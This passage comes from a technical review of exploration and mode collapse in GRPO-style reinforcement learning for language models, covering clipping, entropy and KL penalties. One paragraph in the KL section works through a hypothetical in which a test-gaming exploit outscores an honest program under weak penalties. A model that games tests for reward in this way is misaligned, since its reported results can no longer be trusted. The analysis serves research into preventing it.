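Lochab and colleagues compare GRPO's sampling to a Pólya urn, a classic model of self-reinforcing chance. In its simplest form, the urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. At each step, someone draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same color. After any number of draws, every possible split of the added balls between red and blue is equally likely. After two draws, for example, the added balls have a one-third chance each of being both red, both blue or one of each.

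The share of red balls therefore settles at a value that can be anywhere between 0 and 1. The chance that either color ends up with more than 99% of the balls is only 2%. The classic urn shows how identical starts can lead to different lasting outcomes, but one color need not take over almost all the balls.

The urn differs from ordinary policy gradient in how the shares change on average. If 60% of the balls are red, the next ball added is red 60% of the time, so the expected share stays at 60%. Ordinary policy gradient instead tends to raise the larger share. The urn is closer to natural policy gradient, which also leaves the ratio to chance. The urn's share settles because each new ball is a smaller fraction of the total, much as the training signal fades when accuracy rises. Lochab and colleagues overstate the similarity when they call the two processes identical.

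*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) offers a second comparison, this time with evolution. It shows that GRPO's average dynamics resemble the replicator equation, a model of natural selection in which a type's share of the population grows if its fitness is above average. The paper groups responses into types, much like the strategies here, and allows the checker to make mistakes. If the checker accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, wrong answers die out and the correct type with the highest initial probability eventually takes over.

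If the checker accepts both strategies equally often, Rad and colleagues call the result neutral drift, although in their equations the probabilities then stay fixed. In biology, genetic drift is random change in how common a variant is, which occurs because every generation is a finite sample of the one before. A model of average dynamics leaves out this sampling, so it can explain why an initial lead grows, but not why different strategies become dominant in runs that start from an exact tie.

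The results of the controlled experiment fit selection for the more common strategy better than they fit genetic drift without selection. In that explanation, chance determines the winner when no strategy leads at the start. In the standard neutral model of drift, a variant's chance of eventually taking over equals its current share. The leading output in the mildly unequal start had 41% of the correct probability, so under drift alone it would have had only about a 1% chance of winning all five runs.

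### Committal behavior

Feedback between sampling and updating can also lead a run to a strategy that earns less than the best one. Chung, Thomas and colleagues studied this in *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) using bandit problems, where a policy repeatedly chooses one of a few actions, called arms, and receives a reward. Policy-gradient methods usually subtract a baseline from the reward before each update, which in GRPO is the group's average reward. A baseline doesn't change the average update, and researchers had mostly used it to reduce noise.

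One of their problems had arms that paid 1, 0.7 and 0, and the policy initially chose them about 0.6%, 12% and 88% of the time. The researchers calculated the baseline that minimizes the variance of the updates, and also tested baselines 0.5 below and 0.5 above it. They trained the policy 15 times with each baseline, using natural policy gradient. The lower and higher baselines give updates with equal variance, but some runs with the lower one settled on the arm that paid 0.7, while every run with the higher one reached the best arm. Some runs with the minimum-variance baseline also settled on the 0.7 arm, so lower variance did not guarantee a better outcome.

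The sign of the reward minus the baseline explains the difference. Choosing the arm that pays 0.7 makes that arm more likely if the baseline is 0.5, and less likely if the baseline is 0.8. Chung and colleagues call the behavior under the lower baseline committal, because the policy tends to repeat whatever it has just done.

Larger steps make premature commitment more common. In one experiment, the arms gave rewards of 1 and 0 and the baseline was −1, so choosing even the zero-reward arm made it more likely to be chosen again. Of the 100 runs at each step size, 5% ended on the zero-reward arm with the smallest step, 14% with the middle one and 22% with the largest.

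When a group contains both correct and wrong answers, GRPO's baseline gives every wrong answer a negative advantage, which provides some protection against converging on wrong answers. It doesn't stop the policy from settling on one correct strategy by chance, because every correct answer in the group has a positive advantage, so the update reinforces whichever correct strategies the policy happened to sample.

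Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, turned the idea into a number, the committal rate. They imagine that the policy draws the same action a at every step and ask how fast its probability π_t(a) approaches 1:

$$\kappa(a)=\sup\Big\{\alpha\ge 0:\ \limsup_{t\to\infty}\,t^{\alpha}\,[1-\pi_t(a)]<\infty\Big\}$$

A rate of 1 means that the probability of all other actions shrinks roughly like 1/t. The rate is infinite if that probability shrinks exponentially. This difference determines whether a policy can repeat one action forever. Suppose the chance of choosing another action is 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on. The chance of never choosing one is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × …, which approaches zero. If the chance of choosing another action instead halves at every step, the product is 1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × …, which approaches 0.29, so the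 policy has a 29% chance of repeating the same action forever.

Mei and colleagues prove that a method is guaranteed to reach the best action only if its committal rate for every inferior action is at most 1. Ordinary softmax policy gradient has a rate of 1. Natural policy gradient without a baseline has an infinite rate and can fail, although it converges faster when gradients are exact. They use this result to explain why practical methods related to natural policy gradient, such as PPO, are sensitive to the random seed. Running several seeds and keeping the best run therefore reduces the risk of failure. If each run has a 22% chance of failing, for example, the chance that three independent runs all fail is about 1%.

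By their definition, GRPO has a committal rate of zero with fixed rewards, because a group that repeats a single action has equal rewards and produces no update. This satisfies their condition but does not guarantee success, because a policy that never changes also satisfies it.

A suitable baseline can also make natural policy gradient reliable. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that the method reaches the best action with probability 1 when the baseline is the policy's expected reward and the learning rate is suitable. The updates still have unbounded variance, so the baseline helps by making them less aggressive.

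Neither convergence result determines which of several tied strategies a run will reach. Mei and colleagues assume a single best action. The error bound in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* divides by the gap between the best and second-best rewards, so it becomes infinite when the two are equal. With ties, convergence to an optimal policy would mean only that the total probability of correct strategies approaches 1, without determining how that probability is divided among them.

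### A theorem on concentration

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove that under certain conditions a policy will probably concentrate on a single strategy. They count two responses as the same strategy if an update that makes one more likely also makes the other more likely, and if both react similarly to updates on other responses. Among Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's correct solutions to mathematics problems, those that used the same method reinforced each other much more than those that used different methods, so the definition matches ordinary solution methods reasonably well.

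Their first theorem covers GRPO and two variants, DAPO and GSPO. It assumes that the training and test sets are large samples from the same distribution, that the software takes plain gradient-descent steps and samples new rollouts from a freshly updated policy each time, and that test accuracy stays strictly between 0 and 1. The learning rate η, the clipping bound ε and the response length L in tokens must also satisfy

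$$\eta \ll \varepsilon < 1 \ll L \ll 1/\eta \ll L^3$$

For example, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and responses of 4,000 tokens, 1/η is 10⁶ and L³ is 6.4 × 10¹⁰, so the condition holds. With responses of 100 tokens, L³ is 10⁶, the same as 1/η, so the condition fails.

Let ν_α be the probability of strategy α on a given question. For any small ζ and δ, within limits set by the learning rate, there is a step K after which

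$$P\big(\max_\alpha \nu_\alpha \ge 1-\zeta\big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta$$

With ζ = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, for instance, there would be at least a 90% chance that one strategy has at least 95% of the probability. The result holds at each step from K to 1/η, and K is much smaller than the number of tokens in a response.

The proof assumes that interactions between responses stay fixed while strategies compete, and it excludes some cases in which effects cancel. It gives each strategy a fitness, which measures how strongly updates across the whole training set favor it, and a lemma rules out exact ties in fitness. Two strategies that earn the same reward on one question can still differ in fitness if one also works on many other questions. Huang and colleagues point out that training can therefore suppress a correct but specialized method.

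The theorem is therefore more about selection than luck. It shows that some strategy will dominate, but not that different runs will end with different strategies. If the strategies differ greatly in fitness, repeated runs may well end with the same one.

Their second theorem connects the number of strategies to accuracy. For N test questions, it gives a lower bound on the number of usable strategies S:

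$$|S| = \Omega\big(m\,N^{P-\gamma}\big)$$

Here P is accuracy and m is the smallest number of strategies that any question has at the start. The symbol Ω means "at least, up to a constant factor". The quantity γ is an upper limit on the share of questions for which some response gives the correct answer to a different question. γ must be small, so the answers need to be varied.

Huang and colleagues argue from the two theorems that accuracy must eventually fall, because training reduces the number of strategies and high accuracy requires many of them. The bound leaves a constant unspecified, so it doesn't predict when the fall will happen or at what accuracy. It also doesn't apply to GPQA, a science test with four answer choices, where γ is close to 1. They therefore treat GPQA as an exception, on which a policy can concentrate on fewer strategies without losing accuracy.

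In their experiments on harder mathematics, accuracy rose and then dropped abruptly under all five standard recipes. Two of these recipes used divergence penalties, which they prove cannot always prevent concentration. They tracked concentration indirectly, with an index that compares the gradients of the rollouts in a group. The index is about 1 when the gradients are unrelated and equals the group size when they are identical. In a GRPO run, the index rose above a warning threshold of 1.013 early in training, well before accuracy fell. This fits their account, but the index could also rise because responses become more alike in wording.

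Huang and colleagues expect occasional runs without a collapse because the first theorem holds only with high probability. One run could therefore fail while another with the same recipe continues to improve. But δ can be almost as small as the learning rate, so exceptions should be extremely rare where the theorem's conditions hold exactly. When a run keeps several strategies, a more plausible explanation may be that one of the assumptions didn't hold. For instance, two strategies may have been so close in fitness that neither could displace the other in the time available.

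## How clipping limits or preserves exploration

A rare strategy survives only if updates can raise its probability before the model stops sampling it. Clipping limits how much each batch of rollouts can raise a token's probability, and the limit is tightest for rare tokens.

### The four cases

Whether clipping blocks an update depends on the sign of the advantage and on the importance ratio. The cases below use 0.2 for both bounds.

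| Token is in a | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rollout (positive advantage) | Update raises its probability | Update raises its probability | No push |
| Wrong rollout (negative advantage) | No push | Update lowers its probability | Update lowers its probability |

Clipping removes the gradient that would move a token's probability further past the bound, but it does not bring the probability back. The probability can still move past the bound because one update may overshoot and because updates on other tokens change it through the shared weights.

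The clipping bounds are proportional to a token's starting probability. In a correct rollout, a token that starts at 1% stops being pushed up at 1.2%. For a token that starts at 90%, the upper bound would be 108%, so clipping never limits its increase, and the same is true of any token that starts above about 83%. The lower bound can limit a token at any starting probability. In a wrong rollout, the downward push stops at 72% for a token that starts at 90% and at 0.8% for one that starts at 1%.

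Each new batch resets the ratios to 1, so the bounds limit how fast a token's probability can change, but not how far. If a token started at 1% and rose by the full 20% of its current value with every batch, it would pass 50% after 22 batches. The probability of a strategy can grow faster than that of any one of its tokens. If a strategy depends on five unlikely choices and each becomes 20% more likely, the whole sequence becomes about 2.5 times as likely.

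### A higher upper bound

Yu and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, trained Qwen2.5-32B with 16 updates per batch of rollouts. Entropy fell quickly, and the responses in some groups were nearly identical. The tokens that hit the upper bound had an average probability below 20%. Their remedy, Clip-Higher, raises the upper bound from 0.2 to 0.28. A token at 1% can then rise to 1.28% in one batch, and at that rate would pass 50% after 16 batches instead of 22. They kept the lower bound at 0.2 because loosening it would let updates push rare tokens in wrong rollouts toward zero.

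Yu and colleagues found that entropy stayed higher with the new bound, and Jin and colleagues also found much higher entropy after the same change. The evidence that it improves accuracy is weaker. Adding Clip-Higher raised the AIME 2024 score from 36 to 38 points, as one of a series of changes that together raised it from 30 to 50. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so two points is less than one problem, and Yu and colleagues list a single score for each stage.

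### Why the two bounds have opposite effects

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, used random rewards to separate the effect of clipping from that of the reward. If a coin flip decides which rollouts count as correct, advantages are unrelated to probability. The covariance formula then predicts no change in entropy, so any first-order change must come from clipping.

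Suppose an early update raises a rare token's probability from 1% to 1.3%, and the token appears equally often in rewarded and penalized rollouts in the rest of the batch. The upper clip removes the updates that would raise the probability further but keeps those that would lower it, so on average the probability falls back. If the early update had instead lowered the probability to 0.7%, the lower clip would remove only the updates that would lower it further, and on average it would recover. The upper clip therefore lowers entropy by reducing the probability of rare tokens, while the lower clip raises entropy by helping them recover.

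For natural policy gradient, the result of Park and colleagues has this form:

$$\delta H \approx c\,\big[P_{\text{low}}\,(\bar s_{\text{low}}-H)\;-\;P_{\text{high}}\,(\bar s_{\text{high}}-H)\big]$$

Here P_low is the probability of drawing a token whose ratio is below the lower bound, and s̄_low is the average of −ln p over those tokens. P_high and s̄_high are the same quantities for tokens whose ratio is above the upper bound, and c is a positive constant. The entropy H is the average of −ln p over all tokens, so the differences s̄_low − H and s̄_high − H are each positive when the tokens beyond that bound are rarer than average.

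This condition usually holds in language models, because at most positions a single token has nearly all the probability. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one token had at least 90% of the probability at 78% of positions before training and at 92% after 360 steps. A freshly initialized network has an almost uniform distribution, and training one with random rewards left its entropy roughly constant. The proofs cover one step from one sampled token, so they give the direction of the effect but not its size in a full run.

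Park and colleagues tested the predicted direction of these effects with real rewards and the AdamW optimizer. They gave four copies of Qwen2.5-3B the same first update, then varied only the clipping in the second. Compared with no clipping, the lower clip alone raised entropy by 0.0005, the upper clip alone lowered it by 0.0016, and both together lowered it by 0.0009. These changes are tiny because they come from one update, but they have the predicted signs even though AdamW carries over momentum and all contexts share weights.

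In their full runs with random rewards and both bounds at 0.2, the upper clip also lowered entropy more than the lower clip raised it. This fits the finding of Jin and colleagues that removing both bounds left more entropy than keeping them. Clipping causes only part of the fall in entropy under real rewards. Removing just the upper bound made entropy rise under random rewards, but under real rewards it only made the fall smaller.

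### Gains from random rewards

Some models have improved at mathematics after training on random rewards. Shao and colleagues found large gains for Qwen's mathematics models and attributed them to the upper clip, which lets the probability of already likely responses rise the most. Park and colleagues suggest that the main effect of such training is lower entropy, which they observed in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models. On this view, the model gives its most likely answer more often, which helps if that answer is usually right.

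In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Peter Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested these explanations by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B several times on coin-flip rewards, with and without clipping. When they trained without clipping, entropy rose and accuracy on MATH500, a mathematics test, often improved. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, but in the runs that used it, entropy fell and accuracy sometimes declined. Coin-flip rewards can therefore improve accuracy without clipping or a fall in entropy.

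The rise in entropy without clipping comes from second-order effects, which the covariance formula leaves out. For a policy with two options, Peter Chen and colleagues calculate that random rewards lower entropy on average if both probabilities are between 17.6% and 82.4%, and raise it if the split is more lopsided, which is typical of language models.

They explain the gains by arguing that random labels do less damage to strong models. In a group of 16 rollouts, the correct ones together lose an expected 4 units of advantage (before division by the standard deviation) if eight are correct, and 1.75 if 14 are. But in both cases this is all the advantage that accurate labels would have given them, so their expected advantage is zero. The calculation helps explain why accuracy fluctuates less in strong models, but not why it rises.

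The cause of the gains is therefore unsettled, but accuracy can change a lot without guidance from the reward. When Peter Chen and colleagues trained the same model on harder problems, its accuracy followed something like a random walk. If the reward is weak or noisy, this kind of random drift may account for part of the difference between two runs.

### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

Clip-Higher loosens the upper bound for every token, whereas Cui and colleagues restrain updates on the few tokens that contribute most to the fall in entropy. Both of their methods first score every token in the batch. The score is the product of two differences, the token's log-probability minus the batch average log-probability and its advantage minus the batch average advantage. A high score means the update is likely to lower entropy.

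Clip-Cov leaves 0.02% of the batch's tokens out of the update, choosing them at random from those that score between 1 and 5. KL-Cov selects the highest-scoring 0.2% of tokens for a 7-billion-parameter model, or 0.02% for a 32-billion-parameter one. It keeps these tokens in the update but adds a KL penalty on them, which discourages the model from moving away from the policy that sampled them.

At low entropy, Clip-Cov mostly keeps rare tokens in wrong rollouts from becoming even less likely, much as a tighter lower clipping bound would. For example, suppose policy entropy is 0.3, so that the average log-probability is −0.3, and the average advantage is zero. If two of eight rollouts are correct, an almost certain token in a correct rollout scores at most 0.3 × 1.73 ≈ 0.52, which is too low for Clip-Cov to select it. A token with 1% probability in a wrong rollout scores (−4.61 + 0.3) × (−0.58)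 ≈ 2.5.

The documentation of the training library verl, *Recipe* (2025), lists average scores on seven mathematics tests.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| Clip-Higher | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

Neither method guarantees a stable run. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) reports a Clip-Cov run of a 7-billion-parameter model whose accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000 and stayed near zero. The responses grew until they hit the length limit, and the share with an answer in the required format dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%. When every rollout in a group fails, all advantages are zero, so the reward provides no gradient for recovery, and Clip-Cov can't provide one because it only removes updates.

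### Bounds that depend on probability

*Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (Kun Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) sorts updates into four regions by the sign of the advantage and the token's probability.

| Region | Rollout | Token | Effect on entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Correct | Likely | Falls |
| E2 | Correct | Unlikely | Rises |
| E3 | Wrong | Likely | Rises |
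| E4 | Wrong | Unlikely | Falls |

The dividing line is approximately the threshold of e^(−H) from the entropy theory. To test the regions one at a time, Kun Chen and colleagues counted tokens above 70% as likely and tokens below 30% as unlikely, and the measured entropy moved as the table predicts. (One list in their paper describes E4 as raising entropy, which contradicts both their derivation and their measurements.)

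Raising a fixed upper bound admits more E2 updates, which raise entropy, but also some E1 updates, which lower it. Kun Chen and colleagues therefore make the bound shrink as the token becomes more likely, using ε = αp + β with a negative α. With hypothetical α = −0.3 and β = 0.35, a token at 1% can rise to 1.35% and a token at 50% to 59%. A token at 90% now has a limit too, at about 96%. This upper bound made entropy rise steadily in their training runs. A lower bound of the same shape admits more E4 updates and fewer E3 updates, and it made entropy fall steadily.

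They combined the two bounds into schedules. One raises entropy in the first half of training and lowers it in the second. Another, oscillatory decay, switches between the bounds based on the run's current entropy. When entropy falls to 20% of its starting value, the schedule switches to the upper bound, which raises it. When entropy passes a ceiling that falls during training, the schedule switches to the lower bound, which reduces it. Two runs under this rule should stay within a similar range of entropy, even if they diverge by chance for a while. They could still settle on different strategies, because the rule responds only to entropy.

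### Entropy explosion and the quantile baseline

Preventing entropy collapse can cause the opposite problem, which Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) call entropy explosion. In *Quantile Advantage Estimation*, they trained Qwen3-8B-Base with DAPO's settings. Clip-Higher prevented collapse, but entropy rose sharply between steps 10 and 80. After step 100, it stayed high and volatile while accuracy stalled.

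The extra randomness did not bring lasting variety. At step 20, the tokens at high-entropy positions included many words such as "wait" and "perhaps", which often mark a change of approach. By step 80, formulaic words such as "so" and "let" had largely replaced them.

Lowering the upper clipping bound did not remove the plateau late in training. Scores on AIME 2024 were 32.3 with a bound of 0.20, 34.9 with 0.22, 34.2 with 0.24 and 40.6 with 0.26. The score with 0.26 was slightly better than with 0.28. Wu and colleagues found that rollouts with negative advantages accounted for most of the growth in entropy. This fits region E3, where penalizing likely tokens spreads probability to others.

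They blame GRPO's baseline, the group average, and replace it with a quantile. When rewards are 0 or 1, the new baseline is 0 if the share of correct rollouts is at most 1 − K, where K is a chosen setting, and 1 if the share is higher. With K = 0.4, the dividing line is 60% correct. If two of eight rollouts are correct, the baseline is 0, each correct rollout gets an advantage of +2.31, and the wrong ones get zero. If six are correct, the baseline is 1, the correct rollouts get zero, and each wrong one gets −2.31. The model therefore learns only from the rare correct rollouts on hard prompts and the remaining wrong ones on easy prompts. With a well-chosen K, about 80% of responses had an advantage of zero. Entropy stayed stable, and pass@1 kept improving past the point where DAPO had stalled, while pass@16 was about the same.

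Wu and colleagues also offer a proof that, among all baselines from 0 to 1, a baseline of 0 produces the lowest entropy after one small update and a baseline of 1 the highest. The proof is flawed because it assumes that each logit changes by ηpA on average, which is correct only if the advantages average zero, and with these baselines they generally do not. When this is corrected, any fixed baseline cancels out of the average update, as it should, so the observed stability must have another source. Possible sources are sampling noise, the interaction with clipping, and the fact that the software sets the baseline after the group's rewards are known.

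The quantile baseline may also speed up lock-in on hard prompts, though nobody appears to have tested this. On those prompts it reinforces every correct rollout and neither reinforces nor penalizes wrong ones, so the first correct strategy that a run happens to sample gets a large boost. This resembles the committal behavior that Chung and colleagues observed with low baselines.

### Is clipping a good limit on policy change?

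Clipping is a cheap substitute for a trust region, a limit on how far the whole distribution may move between the policy that samples the rollouts and the policy under training. Theory guarantees improvement only if that movement is small. A common measure of it is the total variation distance, half the sum of all the absolute changes in probability:

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}=\tfrac12\sum_a|\pi(a)-\mu(a)|=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\big[\,|\rho_a-1|\,\big]$$

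Clipping checks |ρ − 1| only for the sampled token, where ρ is the token's probability under the current policy π divided by its probability under the sampling policy μ. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is a poor estimate of the average of |ρ − 1| over the tokens that μ could have sampled. If a token's probability rises from 0.01% to 1%, ρ is 100 and clipping blocks further increases, although only about one percentage point of probability has moved. If a token's probability falls from 99% to 80%, ρ is about 0.81, which is still within the clipping bounds, although 19 points have moved.

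Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO) instead blocks an update if the distribution has already moved more than a set distance and the update would move it further. Its simplest version measures this distance by the change in the sampled token's probability. A threshold of 0.15, for example, would permit the rise to 1% but stop the fall before it reached 80%.

Qi and colleagues tested several methods on 1,460 problems that their starting model could already solve, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy in training. DPPO came close, while training without any limit collapsed. They then looked for the smallest rule that would prevent the collapse, and found that it was enough to block penalties on tokens whose probability had already dropped by 50 percentage points or more. Such updates never exceeded 0.5% of the total. A threshold of 80 percentage points was too loose to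 prevent the collapse.

They also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with the bounds removed only for tokens below 10%. Removing only the upper bound kept entropy high but hardly sped up learning. When only the lower bound was removed, the model learned quickly at first, but its reward then dropped as entropy collapsed. Removing both made training fast and stable. The entropy results match Park and colleagues' finding that the two bounds have opposite effects on entropy.

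How much a run needs clipping depends on the setup. Jin and colleagues removed clipping in runs with few updates per batch and saw no instability. Peter Chen and colleagues removed it while training R1-Distill-Llama-8B on random rewards. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but around step 150 the gradients exploded and accuracy fell sharply.

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) clips whole responses instead of individual tokens. It computes one ratio for each response, the geometric mean of its token ratios. If one token in a 1,000-token response doubles in probability and the others stay the same, the response's ratio is only 2^(1/1000) ≈ 1.0007. One rare token therefore can't trigger clipping at the usual bounds, and GSPO needs much narrower ones. When a response does cross a bound, all of its tokens stop contributing to the gradient, including those that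 have barely changed. Huang and colleagues' theorem on concentration also covers GSPO, so under the theorem's conditions GSPO does not preserve several strategies either.

CISPO caps the importance ratio but keeps the token in the update. If a token in a correct rollout has a ratio of 1.5, GRPO stops raising its probability, while CISPO with a cap of 1.2 continues to raise it, using a weight of 1.2 instead of 1.5. Rare tokens can then keep becoming more likely, but the policy can also move far from the one that sampled the rollouts. In the small test by Qi and colleagues, CISPO collapsed sooner than the same method without a cap, and it was unstable in one of their larger experiments. They suspect that the cap removes too much of the signal from rare tokens. These comparisons come from the developers of a rival method.

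### Two runs with the same bounds

If two runs use the same clipping bounds, the bounds can't cause the difference between them, but they can change how strongly each run responds to chance. Suppose a token has a probability of about 1% in both runs, and only one run samples it in a correct rollout. After that batch, its probability is roughly 1.2% in that run, or 1.28% with Clip-Higher, and still about 1% in the other. One such sample makes little difference under either bound, so a large gap takes many batches to build. Under symmetric clipping, a token above 83% can rise to 100% without reaching the upper bound, so clipping slows the recovery of a rare strategy more than the final rise of a common one.

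The loss of variety also doesn't require clipping. Entropy still fell when Jin and colleagues made only one update per batch, a setting in which clipping has almost no effect.

Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct three times with each setting of the clipping bounds, and their results suggest that the bounds can affect how much final accuracy varies between runs. With both bounds at 0.2, the standard deviation of average accuracy on MATH500 was 2.0 points. It rose to 11.0 without the upper bound and 12.5 without the lower bound. With only three runs, though, one bad result can produce a spread this large. If two runs score the same and the third scores 19 points lower, the standard deviation is 11. On AIME 2025, removing the upper bound instead reduced the standard deviation from 1.8 points to 0.2.

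## What the KL penalty and its reference model hold in place

Clipping limits how far the policy moves with each batch of rollouts, but these moves can add up over a run. The KL penalty limits the total drift because it measures the policy's distance from a reference model that normally stays fixed.

### The best policy under the penalty

For one prompt, the penalized objective is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

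where y runs over all possible responses and r is the reward. To find the policy that maximizes it, define

$$G(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives r = β(ln G − ln π_ref + ln Z). When we substitute this into the objective, the reference terms cancel:

$$J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,G)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is highest when the divergence is zero, so the best policy is G itself. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use this result to compare any two responses:

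$$\frac{G(y_1)}{G(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\;e^{(r_1-r_2)/\beta}$$

The same formula holds for two strategies if all the responses within each strategy earn the same reward.

When the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1, so the optimum keeps the reference model's ratio at any β. When they differ, a smaller β moves the optimum further from that ratio. A reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by e ≈ 2.7 at β = 0.1, by about 22,000 at β = 0.01, and by e¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7 × 10⁴³ at β = 0.001.

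The penalty can therefore determine which of two strategies is more likely under the optimal policy. Suppose an honest program passes 90% of the tests and earns 0.9, while an exploit earns 1.0 but is 1,000 times rarer in the reference model. The two are equally likely under the optimal policy when β = 0.1 / ln 1000 ≈ 0.014, and the honest program is more likely only when β is larger.

### Why runs can become more alike without becoming diverse

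The reward doesn't distinguish between equally correct strategies, but the penalty does. Suppose the reference model uses one correct strategy 30% of the time and another 20%, and is wrong the other 50%. The optimum raises the probability of a correct answer to 73% at β = 1 and to 99.995% at β = 0.1. In both cases the first strategy accounts for 60% of the correct answers, so every run that reaches the optimum ends with the same 60/40 split.

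That division can be very uneven. If the reference model uses the two strategies 24% and 1% of the time, every run that reaches the optimum uses the first for 96% of its correct answers. The rare strategy rises from 1% to about 4% of all answers, but its share of the correct answers stays at 4%. If the rewards differ and β is small, the optimum puts almost all its probability on the higher-reward strategy, and the runs that reach it agree because they have all lost the same alternatives.

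The incentive to restore the reference ratio is also weak. In the 30% and 20% example, ordinary policy gradient would raise the first strategy's share to 93% by the time accuracy reached 99.9%. If all answers are correct, a share of 93% instead of 60% adds 0.29β to the penalty. That is 0.029 at β = 0.1 and 0.0003 at β = 0.001, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The penalty should therefore reduce differences between seeds more at β = 0.1 than at β = 0.0001. Later evidence covers repeated runs at both of these settings.

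*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that KL regularization prevents mode collapse, but only in the sense that every action keeps a probability above zero. An action with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ meets that condition, although no run would ever sample it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure toward collapse to the expected-reward objective itself, and the KL penalty counters that pressure only if the developer tunes its coefficient β carefully. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's probability, so that rare successes count for more.

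GX-Chen and colleagues instead change the reward so that the optimum becomes even. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), picks the good response z that the reference model finds most likely, and gives every other good response y the reward

$$\bar r(y)=r(z)+\beta\big(\ln\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)-\ln\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)$$

The bonus exactly offsets the higher probability that the reference model gives z. At β = 0.1, for example, a correct response that is ten times less likely than z under the reference model earns an extra 0.23, and the optimal policy makes the two equally likely. GX-Chen and colleagues report that MARA improved both quality and diversity in language models and in models that design molecules.

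### Fixed penalties and the concentration theorem

In a third theorem, Huang and colleagues extend their analysis of fitness, which can differ between equally rewarded strategies, to fixed KL and Jensen–Shannon (JS) penalties. The JS divergence compares each of two distributions with their average and never exceeds ln 2.

The theorem applies early in training, for a number of steps much smaller than the number of tokens in a response. In that period, they treat each strategy's fitness as a fixed reward R. The best mix of strategies ν then maximizes the average of R minus β times the divergence. If Δ is the gap in R between the best and second-best strategies, then for any small ε there is a finite threshold C such that

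$$\frac{\Delta}{\beta}\ge C\quad\Rightarrow\quad \max_\alpha \nu_\alpha\ge 1-\varepsilon$$

A large enough fitness gap makes one strategy dominate despite the penalty. The proof gives these thresholds, where ν_ref is the best strategy's probability in the reference model. The last two columns use ν_ref = 0.25, ε = 0.05 and a gap of 0.1.

| Penalty | Threshold C | Value of C | Dominance is certain if β is at most |
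|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL, D(ν‖ν_ref) | ln[(1 − ν_ref)(1 − ε) / (ν_ref ε)] | 4.0 | 0.025 |
| Forward KL, D(ν_ref‖ν) | (1 − ν_ref) / ε | 15 | 0.0067 |
| JS | ln 2 / ε | 13.9 | 0.0072 |

A strong enough penalty can still keep several strategies. The theorem shows only that a penalty isn't guaranteed to do so in every case. To choose β, a developer would also need to know how large fitness gaps are in real runs, which the theorem doesn't establish.

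In the Mesh Learning experiments, the KL penalty made no difference to the best scores on AIME 2026, which were 43.3% for Qwen3-4B and 9.2% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with or without it. Mesh Learning uses a different penalty. It prompts the model with four suggested solution methods per problem, measures how much the log-probability of each method's correct solutions has risen since the start of training, and penalizes differences among the four increases. This raised the Qwen3-4B score to 56.7%, a gain of about four problems, while adding the suggestions to GRPO without Mesh Learning's penalty left it at 43.3%.

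### The two directions of KL

The usual penalty is the reverse KL divergence, which averages over the policy's own responses, whereas the forward divergence averages over the reference model's. They differ most when the policy drops a strategy. If the reference model uses a strategy 1% of the time and the policy never does, the reverse divergence can be as low as ln(1/0.99) ≈ 0.01, while the forward divergence is infinite.

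GX-Chen and colleagues also derive the optimum for a forward penalty:

$$\pi(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda-r(y)}$$

Here Λ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities sum to one. Responses with equal rewards have the same denominator, so the forward penalty also keeps the ratio of their probabilities the same as in the reference model. For two responses with equal reference probabilities and rewards that differ by 0.1, the optimal odds are as follows.

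| β | Odds with reverse KL | Odds with forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 22,000 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| 0.001 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ to 1 | 200 to 1 |

The forward penalty leaves the lower-paying response within reach of sampling even at β = 0.001, though still very rare.

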